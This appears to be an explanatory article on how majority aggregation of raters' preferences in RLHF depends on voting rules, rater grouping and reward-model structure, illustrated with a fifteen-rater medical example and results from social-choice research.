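# Majority aggregation of human feedback and how its results depend on the grouping of raters

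## How raters' comparisons become a choice of AI behaviour

Majority aggregation of human feedback means deciding how an AI system should behave by asking people to compare its possible responses and following what most of them prefer. Developers use it to train chat assistants, to rank finished models and, more rarely, to put a rule of conduct to a vote. The people who compare or score the responses are called raters, and all the raters whose votes count towards one decision make up the rater pool.

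The outcome depends on the raters and how they are grouped, as well as on the responses. A different pool of raters may prefer a different response. The same pool may also produce a different result if the developer first sorts the raters into groups (by country or profession, say), finds what each group prefers and then combines the groups' verdicts. Elections have the same property, and most of the theory comes from social choice, the mathematical study of how individual preferences turn into a collective decision. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of that theory's use in AI, argues that when raters seriously disagree, training on their judgments is no longer only statistical estimation but also becomes a way of aggregating preferences, whether or not the developer thinks of it as one.

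### From a comparison to a trained model

The basic unit is the pairwise comparison. A rater reads a prompt and two responses to it, picks the better one, and often adds how much better it is. Most people find this easier than writing an ideal answer. For qualities such as tone or harmlessness, there may be no single ideal answer to write. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give this as one reason for training on comparisons as well as on demonstrations.

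Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns raters' comparisons into behaviour in three steps. First, developers take a language model trained to predict text and fine-tune it on good answers written by people. Next, they collect comparisons of the model's outputs and fit a reward model to them. This second model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which is higher for responses that raters tend to prefer. Finally, developers train the language model to produce responses with high reward, subtracting a penalty when it drifts too far from its starting point.

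The link between votes and numbers is usually the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response $y$ a score $r(y)$ and sets the chance that a rater prefers $y$ to $z$ at

$$P(y \succ z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(z))}}$$

The chance depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score would not change it. If the scores are equal, the chance is one half. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, uses the same formula but adjusts the language model directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

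The formula uses a single $r$ for all raters because, as Liu and colleagues note, the standard model assumes that they all share the same preferences. Under that assumption, an 8–7 split among fifteen raters is expected when two responses are nearly equal in quality. But the same split could come from eight raters who firmly prefer one response and seven who firmly prefer the other, and the formula does not distinguish between these cases.

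This stage of training now also uses signals other than human comparisons. In constitutional AI, people write a list of principles and a language model compares responses using them. For mathematics and code, automatic checkers can mark an answer right or wrong. Liu and colleagues treat these checkers as a complement to human feedback, since no program can verify whether an answer was tactful. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also considers preference data hard to replace, because nobody can write a precise formula for what people want from a response.

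Current practice mixes these sources. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company aimed its post-training at the values in a written constitution, and it also engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection". Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the text used in reinforcement learning. An outsider cannot work out from either description how much weight the comparisons have relative to the constitution. Written principles do not eliminate disagreement either. As Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) observe in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, somebody has to decide who has a say in the constitution.

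### Where a majority decides

Majority voting can enter this process early, when several raters judge the same pair and someone must combine their answers into one label. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set on which developers check reward models, three raters judged each pair and the majority's preference became the correct answer. The test set excludes pairs on which the raters gave three different answers or most saw no difference. A reward model is therefore marked wrong on a pair if its preference matches the outvoted rater's.

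*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the chip maker NVIDIA, used a more elaborate procedure and released about 40,000 labelled comparisons. Three to five raters scored each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The team kept the three scores closest to one another, dropped the pair if those scores lay more than two points apart, and rounded their average to a whole number. The team published the pairs that rounded to zero but did not train reward models on them.

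Suppose five raters give scores of −2, −2, −1, 3 and 3. All five average 0.2, which rounds to a tie. The three closest average −1.67, which rounds to −2, so the label records a clear preference for the first response and ignores the two raters who thought the second one much better. Wang and colleagues report very high agreement between raters (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce), but they credit the filtering for part of it, so the figure is a poor guide to how far the original raters agreed. They drop the widely split pairs because such a split suggests that the task was too subjective or that raters missed something. That seems right for a bug in a program, but on a question where people hold different values, the split may be the most important information.

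Raters also don't always repeat their own choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) brought ten raters back after three days to repeat comparisons with their earlier choices hidden, and they preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 cases. The sample was small and covered only comparisons of how assistants use what they remember about a user. Slight preferences were so unstable that the study tested models only on strong ones. Still, an 8–7 vote might well go the other way if it were repeated on another day.

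Suppose fifteen raters split 8–7 between two responses and the developer keeps every vote. The reward model's best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores then differ by $\ln(8/7)$, about 0.13, which corresponds to a 53% chance that a rater prefers the leading response, the same as its share of the vote. In the idealised solution of the last training step, however, the probability of a response is proportional to its starting probability times $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is its score and $\beta$ grows as the developer relaxes the penalty for drift. If both responses start out equally likely, the leader takes 53% of the probability at $\beta = 1$, 79% at $\beta = 10$ and 99.9% at $\beta = 50$. Halpern and colleagues warn in general terms that a small gap in reward can move a great deal of probability.

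According to the same survey, many prominent deployments discard the split even earlier. They reduce each pair to its majority label before fitting the model and treat the minority votes as noise. An eight-to-seven vote and a fifteen-to-nothing vote are then recorded identically in the training data. If the model had only one such pair to fit, a larger gap in scores would always fit the label better, so no finite gap would be best. The gap stays limited because the same model must also fit thousands of other pairs.

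Leaderboards apply the comparison to whole models. On Arena, a public site, visitors vote between two anonymous answers, and the site converts the votes into a score for each model. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) that Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first overall in the last week of November 2026, with 1527 ± 10 points from 4,255 votes. Gemini 4 Argon followed with 1520 ± 5 points from 28,856 votes. On the usual Elo scale, also used in chess, a seven-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons. The outlet counts differences within the margin of error as ties. In *Voice Showdown*, Gosai, Gu and colleagues (2026) rank voice assistants for the data company Scale and count a tied vote as half a point, whether the user found both responses good or both bad.

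Finally, people can vote directly on which of several behaviours an assistant should adopt, or which principles its constitution should contain. Halpern and colleagues note that a constitution is itself a product of aggregation, and mention Collective Constitutional AI, a 2024 project that drew on public input to align a language model. The effect of majority rule is easiest to see in this kind of vote, because finding the winner requires only ballots and a rule for counting them, with no reward model.

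### Fifteen raters and a medical question

In a hypothetical case, someone asks an assistant a delicate medical question, and the developer can choose from three behaviours: answer plainly (A), answer with a warning (B), or decline and refer the person to a doctor (C). Fifteen raters from two groups rank the three behaviours. How the groups differ does not matter yet.

| Group | Number of raters | Ranking, best first |
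|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | A, B, C |
| 1 | 2 | B, C, A |
| 2 | 3 | B, A, C |
| 2 | 4 | A, C, B |
| 2 | 3 | C, B, A |

Each ranking contains three pairwise comparisons, so the votes can be counted in three separate contests. The pooled count includes all fifteen raters and ignores their groups. B beats A 8–7, with the votes of the two raters who ranked B-C-A, the three who ranked B-A-C and the three who ranked C-B-A. B also beats C 8–7, with the votes of everyone who ranked A-B-C, B-C-A or B-A-C. A beats C 10–5.

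The margin of one response over another is the number of votes for it minus the number against, or that difference as a share of all raters. B's margin is 1 over A and 1 over C, about 7% of the raters each time, while A's margin over C is 5, or a third of the raters. A Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers to each of the others in one-to-one comparisons. Here it is B, the answer with a warning. Seven raters rank A first and only five rank B first, so a rule that counts only first choices would select A instead.

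A Condorcet winner need not exist. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, X, Y and Z. Four voters rank them X-Y-Z, four X-Z-Y, nine Y-Z-X, four Z-X-Y and two Z-Y-X. X beats Y by 12–11, Y beats Z by 13–10, and Z beats X by 15–8. Every option loses to another, which is called a majority cycle. The cycle arises even though each voter's ranking is consistent, because a different set of voters makes up the majority in each contest.

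A reward model that gives each response one score cannot represent a cycle, because no three numbers can make X higher than Y, Y higher than Z and Z higher than X. Fitting the model will still produce three scores, but they will conflict with at least one of the three majority preferences.

### Composition, division and recombination

A developer makes three separate decisions that people tend to treat as one when they say that an assistant follows "what users prefer" or that its raters were "diverse".

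Composition is the share of each kind of rater in the pool. In the medical example, a third of the raters come from Group 1. In real projects, composition often depends on convenience. Conitzer and colleagues report that developers have hired raters through crowdwork sites and data companies. Developers also let their own users vote, so the pool is whoever chooses to take part. In Gosai and colleagues' voice ranking, for example, 65% of the contests were in English. The recruiting firm may also affect the ratings. Wang and colleagues used two firms, and raters from one mostly expressed clear preferences while those from the other mostly gave ratings near a tie, though easier prompts might also explain the difference.

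Quality control also changes the composition of the rater pool. *Users as Annotators* (2025) addresses the concern that users, unlike hired raters, have no incentive to vote carefully. It proposes pairing a stronger model with a weaker one, estimating from each user's votes how attentive that user is, and filtering the data accordingly. An attentive user should favour the stronger model more often, while a careless one should split evenly. This test is sensible where "stronger" means more accurate, but a user who attentively prefers the weaker model's manner would look careless. The filter could then remove votes that reflect a real preference along with the careless ones.

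A division assigns every rater in the pool to exactly one group. The same fifteen people could be divided by age, by language or by whether they work in medicine. Changing the groups does not change the pooled counts, which stay at 8–7, 8–7 and 10–5. The division can affect the result only if votes are counted within each group first. Recruiting a wide range of raters does not by itself mean that their votes are counted this way. Wang and colleagues drew on more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions, but computed each label from the raters' scores without using their countries.

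Recombination is the rule that turns the groups' results into one or more decisions. In one line of work that Halpern and colleagues review, researchers cluster raters by demographics or inferred preferences and fit a separate reward model to each cluster. This divides the raters but leaves the recombination rule open. The developer might show a user several answers side by side, pick the model that best matches the user's stated preference, or draw one at random.

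When raters' comparisons must produce a single behaviour, the choice of aggregation rule can change the result even if no rater changes a vote. For example, if Group 1 prefers A to B by 3–2 and Group 2 prefers B to A by 6–4, B wins 8–7 when the votes are pooled. If each group gets one vote instead, A and B tie.

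## Choosing the rule that counts the votes

In the medical example, the answer with a warning (B) beats both the plain answer (A) and the referral to a doctor (C) by 8–7, while A beats C by 10–5. The developer still needs a rule that turns these counts into a choice, and for these fifteen raters, some common rules result in A and others in B. In AI training, the rule is easy to overlook because nobody has to name it when it follows from how the developer prepares the votes and fits the reward model.

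### What the common rules choose

Plurality counts only first-place votes, so A would still win if the eight raters who prefer one of the other two options all ranked A last.

The Borda rule uses every contest. If $m(y,z)$ is the margin of $y$ over $z$, a response's Borda score is the sum of its margins against the others:

$$\text{Borda}(y)=\sum_{z\neq y} m(y,z)$$

A scores −1 + 5 = +4 and B scores 1 + 1 = +2. A loses its direct contest with B but scores higher overall because it beats C by a wide margin. The more familiar version of the rule, with two points for a first place and one for a second, always produces the same order. Here it gives A 17 points, B 16 and C 12.

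Other rules choose the Condorcet winner, here B, whenever there is one. They differ in how they handle cycles. The maximin rule chooses the response whose worst margin, $\min_z m(y,z)$, is highest. The Copeland rule chooses the response that wins the most direct contests.

| Rule | What it compares | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | First places | 7 | 5 | 3 | A |
| Borda | Sum of margins | +4 | +2 | −6 | A |
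| Maximin | Worst margin | −1 | +1 | −5 | B |
| Copeland | Contests won | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |
| Maximal lottery | Probability | 0 | 1 | 0 | B |

In a cycle the rules can disagree even more. Conitzer and colleagues constructed a 23-voter cycle in which X beats Y by a margin of 1, Y beats Z by 3 and Z beats X by 7. Maximin selects Y because its only defeat is the narrowest of the three. Borda selects Z, whose margins sum to +4, compared with +2 for Y and −6 for X. All three tie under Copeland, with one win each.

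### The maximal lottery

The last rule in the table comes from game theory. Two players each pick a response without seeing the other's pick, and the first player receives the margin of their response over the second player's. Whatever one player gains the other loses, so the game is zero-sum. A player may also randomise. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities $p$ that does not lose on average against any other set of probabilities $q$:

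$$\sum_{y,z} p(y)\,q(z)\,m(y,z)\ \geq\ 0 \quad \text{for every } q$$

Such a $p$ always exists, by von Neumann's minimax theorem, and is an equilibrium strategy of the game. With the fifteen raters, a player who always picks B gains 1 against A, 0 against B and 1 against C, and so never loses. Any mixture that sometimes picks A or C loses on average to that player. The maximal lottery therefore picks B with certainty, as it would any strict Condorcet winner.

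The maximal lottery is random only when there is no such winner. In the 23-voter cycle, it gives Y a probability of 7/11, X 3/11 and Z 1/11. This mixture has an expected majority margin of zero against each of the three responses.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes this rule as a target for language models. In a simulation where the responses were colours, the model trained with RLHF returned the same arbitrary colour every time. The paper also cites a 2020 result by Brandl and Brandt that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic voting system that satisfies Arrow's axioms, a set of conditions that no ordinary ranking rule can meet all at once.

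Developers can aim at the same equilibrium without scoring each response. Nash learning from human feedback compares a language model's responses with those of its earlier versions and trains the model to win more often. Halpern and colleagues explain that the target of this training is the maximal lottery when there is a single prompt, a finite list of responses and no penalty for drift.

*Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) applies the game to ranking AI agents separately for each kind of prompt or user. It counts every agent with positive probability as a winner, and adds a penalty on concentrated probabilities, which makes the equilibrium unique and keeps it from jumping when the margins change slightly. But in the medical example, where B beats both rivals, the equilibrium gives B only 83% and A 17% when margins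 are shares of the raters and the penalty is 0.05 times the sum of squared probabilities.

### Why a Bradley–Terry reward model follows Borda

A developer who fits a Bradley–Terry reward model to all the votes has, under certain conditions, chosen the Borda rule. Let $P(y\succ z)$ be the share of raters who prefer $y$ to $z$ (one half when the two are the same response), and let $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. If raters compare all pairs equally often, then at the best fit every response $y$ satisfies

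$$\sum_{z}\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)=\sum_{z}P(y\succ z)$$

The left side is the number of wins that the model predicts for $y$ against one opponent of each kind, and the right side is the number it actually won. If the predicted number were too low, raising $r(y)$ would improve the fit. The left side is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every response, so a response with more wins must also have a higher score. Each margin, as a share of the raters, is twice the share of votes won minus one, so ordering responses by wins gives the same order as their Borda scores.

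For the fifteen raters, the best-fitting scores are about 0.18 for A, 0.09 for B and −0.27 for C. These scores give a 52% chance that a rater prefers A to B, although eight of the fifteen prefer B. The mismatch arises because each response has a single score, and A's must also reflect its large win over C. The last training step can then increase A's advantage over B. If all three responses start out equally likely, A gets 70% of the probability at $\beta=10$ and 99% at $\beta=50$, where $\beta$ again measures how far the developer relaxes the penalty for drift.

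Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved the link to Borda for reward models in *Distributional Preference Learning*. Their theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a separate, freely adjustable score for each response. It also allows a small penalty on large scores, so that a best fit exists even when the votes on some pairs are unanimous.

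They then trained a model on artificial data in which the options were numbers between 0 and 1. Everyone valued an option below 0.8 at its own number. For options above 0.8, half the raters valued them at twice their number and half at zero. The average value still rises up to 1, but Borda scores fall sharply at 0.8 because half the raters put the options above that point at the bottom. The trained model's scores closely followed the Borda scores, not the average value.

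### Which pairs the raters see

Raters compare all pairs equally often when each rater ranks a whole set of responses, since a ranking contains every pair once. OpenAI described such a procedure in 2022, with four to nine responses per set. When pairs are drawn at random, some responses may appear more often than others. Halpern and colleagues show that the fitted model then orders responses by a weighted Borda score, which weights each opponent by how often it appears.

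In the medical example, this is enough to change the choice. Let A, B and C make up shares $a$, $b$ and $c$ of the draws. A's weighted score is $-b+5c$ and B's is $a+c$, so B scores higher when $a+b>4c$, that is, when C makes up less than a fifth of the draws. The raters' preferences are the same as before, but the developer has shown them fewer refusals, so A's large win over C counts for less.

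If the frequencies follow no such pattern, the model still matches predicted to observed wins, but it also adjusts for the strength of the opponents each response faced. A response with many wins over weak opponents can then score below one with fewer wins over strong opponents. In a 2020 paper, Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia used uneven comparison counts of this kind to show that a Bradley–Terry fit can contradict the majority's ranking. The fit can also contradict that ranking when the counts are equal, as A's first place in the medical example shows.

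### Near-copies of a response

Uneven frequencies are likely because many of the responses a language model generates for a prompt are paraphrases of one another. If the developer adds three paraphrases of A to the medical example, and raters see no difference between them and the original, C becomes one response in six. That is less than a fifth, so B overtakes A. Adding three paraphrases of B would have the same effect.

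A single near-copy of B is enough to put B ahead of A if raters notice a small flaw in the copy. Suppose B′ adds one clumsy sentence to B, the answer with a warning, and all fifteen raters place B′ directly below B. B's margin of 15 over B′ raises its Borda score to +17, while A's falls to +3. Borda gives this unanimous preference the same weight as any other, even though it reflects only one clumsy sentence.

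*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) formalizes the problem as a requirement that adding a response very close to an existing one should leave the other scores almost unchanged and give the two close responses almost the same score. The standard fit does not meet this requirement, even with a penalty on large scores. The paper's alternative weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies nearer to it than to any other response in the set, so paraphrases that are close together split the weight of their region. This version meets the requirement if raters' preferences change only gradually between similar responses. In an experiment with neural networks, near-copies affected the standard fit significantly more than the weighted one.

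The weights depend on how the developer chooses to measure distance between responses. If A, B and C each occupy a third of the space, A wins again. If the distance measure gives C less than a fifth of the space, B wins. The result now depends on a judgment about which responses are similar, rather than on how many paraphrases the model happened to generate.

Majority rules are less sensitive to paraphrases as long as there is a Condorcet winner. B still beats A, C and every paraphrase of them. In a cycle, the Copeland rule is also sensitive to copies. In the 23-voter example, adding a copy of Z gives Y a second win, and adding a copy of X gives Z a second win. Maximal lotteries are immune to exact copies, but Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can change them, however close the copies are.

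### Majority labels before training

Many developers reduce each pair to its majority label before fitting the reward model. In the medical example, this step changes the choice from A to B, even though it seems like routine data cleaning.

The labels for the three pairs are B over A, B over C and A over C. The Bradley–Terry fit again orders responses by their total wins, but each pair now counts as a single win, so B has two, A has one and C has none. With a small penalty on large scores (0.05 times the sum of their squares), the best-fitting scores are 1.76 for B, 0 for A and −1.76 for C. The model now predicts that 85% of raters prefer B to A, when only 53% do.

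In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) proved the general result that a reward model fitted to majority labels orders responses as the Copeland rule does. It therefore ranks a Condorcet winner first whenever there is one, which includes any response that more than half the raters rank first. It also reproduces the majority's full ranking whenever the pairwise majorities are consistent with one, and ranks one response above another when every rater prefers it. The theorem assumes that every rater ranks all the responses without ties and that the model can give each response any score. In a cycle such as the 23-voter example, the three responses get equal scores, so the labels don't determine which should rank first.

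The same paper proves that when exactly one rater judges each pair, an ordinary fit to these judgments also ranks the Condorcet winner first. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this explains why RLHF works well in practice despite its link to Borda, because cost usually limits each pair to one rater. They admit that the agreement is "largely incidental".

The explanation is weaker than it sounds, because a Condorcet winner among single judgments need not be the response that the whole pool would choose. Suppose the developer draws one of the fifteen raters at random for each of the three pairs. The probability of winning both contests is 8/15 × 8/15, or 28%, for B, 7/15 × 10/15, or 31%, for A, and 16% for C. The other 25% of the time, the three labels form a cycle. A is therefore the most likely winner with one judgment per pair, even though the majority ranks it below B.

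### Reward models that cannot give every response its own score

The results so far allow each response's score to be set independently. A real reward model must also score responses that no rater has seen, so it computes scores from features of the text, which limits the rankings it can produce. In the simplest version, which is linear, the score of a response $y$ is a weighted sum $r(y)=\theta\cdot x_y$ of its numerical features $x_y$, with the same weights $\theta$ for every response.

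Suppose the only feature in the medical example is how much information the response gives: 0 for C, 1 for B and 2 for A. The only strict rankings a linear model can then produce are A-B-C and C-B-A. B can never come first, even with majority labels, and the best fit puts A first whether the developer uses the votes or the labels. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives a similar three-point example.

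A model may still fail to learn the right ranking even when it can represent it. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) began this line of work by testing linear rules against two requirements, or axioms. Pareto optimality requires that a response score higher than another if every rater prefers it. Pairwise majority consistency requires the model to reproduce the majority's ranking if there is one and the features allow it. The Bradley–Terry fit fails both, as does a fit with any of a broad family of loss functions, which measure how badly scores match the votes.

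Their counterexample has three widely spaced responses, each with a near-copy. The raters disagree about the three but all prefer one near-copy, c′, to its original, c. Those three responses almost entirely determine the weights, and under those weights c scores above c′. Nasipuri and colleagues found an incorrect weight vector in the proof but report that the theorem holds once the vector is corrected.

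*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the failure with a single-rater example. Three responses have features a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−δ, δ), where δ is tiny. The rater cares mostly about the second feature and ranks them a, c, b. If the weight vector must have length one, the best fit puts nearly all the weight on the first feature, because that feature clearly separates a from the other two. The model then scores c below b, although the rater ranked c above b. With several raters, this failure doesn't require an explicit limit on the weights, because opposing votes on the same pair already make large score differences increase the loss.

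Ge and colleagues show that a linear fit to majority labels satisfies pairwise majority consistency. They also show that no linear rule can guarantee Pareto optimality if it uses only the winner of each pairwise contest, because the winners alone do not show which preferences are unanimous. Their rule fills the ranking from the top, never reversing a unanimous preference. At each place it puts the response with the most contest wins among those that a linear score over the features could put there. The rule satisfies both requirements if a linear score can also express each rater's own ranking.

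Hollender and Kraiczy prove that both failures can still occur in a more flexible model, where the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree in the features. Pareto optimality can also fail for small neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded weights. The counterexamples grow with the model, and the polynomial construction uses eight responses for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. The construction does not show how often failures occur in a large reward model trained on ordinary data.

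They also try changing the data. If the differences between compared responses all have the same length and are spread evenly over all directions, a linear fit regains Pareto optimality under suitable assumptions, but pairwise majority consistency can still fail. Real comparisons are far less uniform, so the result mainly supports choosing comparisons more carefully. Hollender and Kraiczy concede that a large pool of raters will seldom be unanimous. They consider Pareto optimality a more realistic requirement when the voters are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and one response is better on all of them.

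Nasipuri and colleagues keep the linear model but add an individual correction to each response's score. They find the smallest total correction that satisfies both axioms with a minimum gap $\eta$ between scores. If the majority preferences form a cycle, they drop enough of them to break it and keep all the unanimous ones. In the one-feature medical example, the smallest correction raises B's score by $1.5\eta$ and leaves A and C unchanged.

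That correction is specific to one response, so it can't be applied to responses the model has never seen. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a second method, which chooses the linear weights and the corrections together. It penalizes both the total correction and the linear part's own violations, and a parameter sets how much each violation counts. Only the linear part is used on new responses. On a dataset of real preferences called Machine Deliberation, that part violated the two axioms 16.12% less often than a linear Bradley–Terry model, but most of the violations remained.

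### What speaks for each rule

Borda's main advantage is that it uses more of each ranking. A response that nearly everyone finds acceptable can beat one that has narrow majority support and strong opposition, so people often call Borda a compromise rule. Halpern and colleagues also report the usual criticism that it favours bland responses over distinctive ones. But Borda does not always favour the compromise. In the medical example, four raters put B last and five put A last, yet A still beats B because seven raters put A first. Borda also satisfies reinforcement: if two separate groups choose the same response, so does the combined pool.

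Majority rules are easier to defend to the people who voted. If the developer deploys A, eight of the fifteen raters can point out that they preferred B. But the Copeland rule and majority labels ignore the size of a majority, so A's 10–5 win over C counts no more than an 8–7 win. Maximin and maximal lotteries use the margins, but the margins don't affect the result when there is a Condorcet winner.

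None of these rules measures how much an outcome matters to each rater. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions assistant whose users are mostly well off. Most users find it mildly annoying to read about a grant for low-income students, but a few need the information to afford college. Both a majority vote and a Bradley–Terry fit would remove any mention of the grant. They prove that no deterministic method can always rank outcomes by their average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They also point out that giving more weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

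They found a practical effect of such mixing in a public dataset where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They tested reward models on pairs of responses to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness votes scored the harmful response higher in 3.7% of pairs, compared with 52.4% for one trained only on helpfulness and 25.1% for one trained on both. Their alternative model predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. Judging responses by the low end of that range cut the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

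Raters can also vote strategically. Under Borda, two of the three raters who rank B-A-C could pretend to prefer C to A. A's score would drop from +4 to 0, and their favourite, B, would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn of this incentive in RLHF, but raters can manipulate maximin in the same way. If two of the three A-B-C raters report A-C-B, C beats B 9–6 and the majorities form a cycle. A then wins because its worst defeat is the smallest.

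Halpern and colleagues report one formal comparison that favours the maximal lottery. In this comparison, each rater assigns every response a value between 0 and 1 and votes according to a Bradley–Terry model, where $k$ measures how sharply raters respond to differences in value. For large $k$, choosing the Borda winner can in the worst case reduce average value by a factor of at least about $k$, and perhaps of order $k^2$. For the maximal lottery, the factor is at most about $k/2$, and no rule can guarantee a smaller factor if each rater makes a single comparison. These are worst cases, so they do not establish which rule would serve ordinary raters better.

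Some would object to any rule that always gives B after an 8–7 vote. Xiao and colleagues propose that if 60% of raters prefer one of two responses, the assistant should produce it 60% of the time. An unamplified Bradley–Terry model does this when its formula fits the votes exactly. Such variety may be welcome in jokes or poems, but two people who ask the same delicate medical question could receive different kinds of answer by chance.

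## How much preferences differ between groups of raters

In the medical example, Group 1 prefers the plain answer (A) to the answer with a warning (B), while Group 2 prefers B to A. If real groups never differed like this, a developer could pool the votes and ignore who cast them. Studies of real raters mostly find modest differences between the averages of demographic groups, which can still decide a close vote, and much wider variation among people within each group.

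### Why raters disagree

Two raters may choose different responses because they want different things from an assistant. For example, one may think adults should get plain medical facts, while the other thinks the assistant has a duty to include a warning. They may also find both responses acceptable and differ only in which they like slightly more, or one of them may have misread a response or clicked without much thought. Outvoted raters have a better reason to complain when the disagreement is about values than when it comes from a slight preference or a mistake.

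Noise alone can produce a lot of disagreement. In the earlier example of raters repeating their own comparisons, they made the same choice only 68% of the time. Suppose each rater has a fixed preference and votes against it by mistake with probability $e$. The rater then gives the same answer twice with probability

$$(1-e)^2+e^2$$

which equals 0.68 when $e=0.2$. Two different raters with identical preferences would also agree only 68% of the time. This is only a rough guide, but it means that nearly a third of pairs of raters could disagree without any difference in what they want. Such mistakes also make groups look more alike than they are. If 60% of a group truly prefers A and a fifth of its votes are mistakes, A gets only 56%.

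In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where several answers are acceptable. Their opening example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. They took topics from Malaysian online discussions and had 20 Malaysian raters judge three responses to each of 107 prompts, with three raters per prompt. Raters marked each response as acceptable or not and gave a reason, without having to pick a winner. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were acceptable to two or more of the three raters. On these prompts, a rule that keeps only the most accepted response would discard at least one other that most raters accepted.

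The 79% depends heavily on how readily these raters accepted responses. They accepted 625 of 963, or 65%. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The 79% is therefore evidence that raters often found more than one response acceptable, but not that they agreed on which ones. Their written reasons are better evidence that they had thought about their choices. On a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three raters accepted practical career advice, and two also accepted a response that weighed moral principle against career obligations. Chua and colleagues present the study as a demonstration that the problem can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is in Malaysia.

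Rankings and forced choices hide this kind of agreement. Suppose each of the fifteen raters in the medical example would accept their top two behaviours. Then eleven accept B, ten accept A and nine accept C, so all three have majority support, and the 8–7 vote between A and B only shows which of the two more raters prefer. If each rater would accept only their first choice, the rankings are the same, but seven accept A, five accept B and three accept C, so no behaviour has a majority.

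### Group differences in ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) traced group differences from the ratings to the trained model. They built on jury learning, a 2022 method that predicts individual raters' judgments so that minority views do not disappear in a vote, and on DICES, a 2023 dataset that treats disagreement about the safety of chatbot conversations as information. They recruited 1,095 raters in the United States and Germany through Prolific, which supplies paid research participants. Each rater judged five responses on five scales (toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness), for a total of 27,375 ratings.

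All the prompts concerned gender, and many came from tests designed to provoke bad answers. A language model without safety filters wrote the responses, and it was sometimes told to answer as a believer in patriarchy or as an empathetic person. So raters saw more provocative material than most users of an assistant would, which probably made differences between men and women easier to find.

The paper reports that men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black raters rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than White raters did. Both percentages are changes in odds. If half of the women agreed that a response was toxic, about 45% of otherwise similar men would agree (an odds ratio of 0.82). For emotional awareness, 50% agreement among White raters would correspond to 59% among Black raters, and 50% among liberals to 56% among conservatives. Ratings did not differ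 significantly between raters in Germany and the United States on any of the five scales.

Ali and colleagues estimated 70 such effects, fourteen for each scale. Seven were significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce three or four. Chance is an unlikely explanation for four of the seven (p of about 0.001 or less), including the higher emotional-awareness ratings from Black raters.

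Agreement within the groups was low. The paper measures it with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how much raters of the same item disagree, $D_o$, with how much they would disagree if the ratings were shuffled among items, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. For toxicity, it was 0.38 among women and among men, 0.39 among liberals, 0.33 among conservatives, 0.35 among White raters and 0.44 among Black raters. An alpha of 0.38 means that two women's ratings of the same response differ, on average, 62% as much as two ratings paired at random. None of these groups is close to having a single view that a developer could follow.

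### Training a separate model on each group's ratings

Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned a separate model on each group's ratings, using direct preference optimisation and equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. They repeated this with seven base models. They used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to classify each response as emotionally aware or not and to score its toxicity from 0 to 1.

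Models trained on liberals' ratings produced emotionally aware responses 5.0 percentage points more often than models trained on conservatives' ratings. Models trained on White raters' ratings did so 4.7 points more often than models trained on Black raters' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored about 0.034 (3.4 points) lower on a 0-to-1 toxicity scale than models trained on men's. The paper's detailed results give slightly different values for these three gaps (0.049, 0.046 and 0.035, respectively). Training on one group's toxicity ratings had no measurable effect on emotional awareness.

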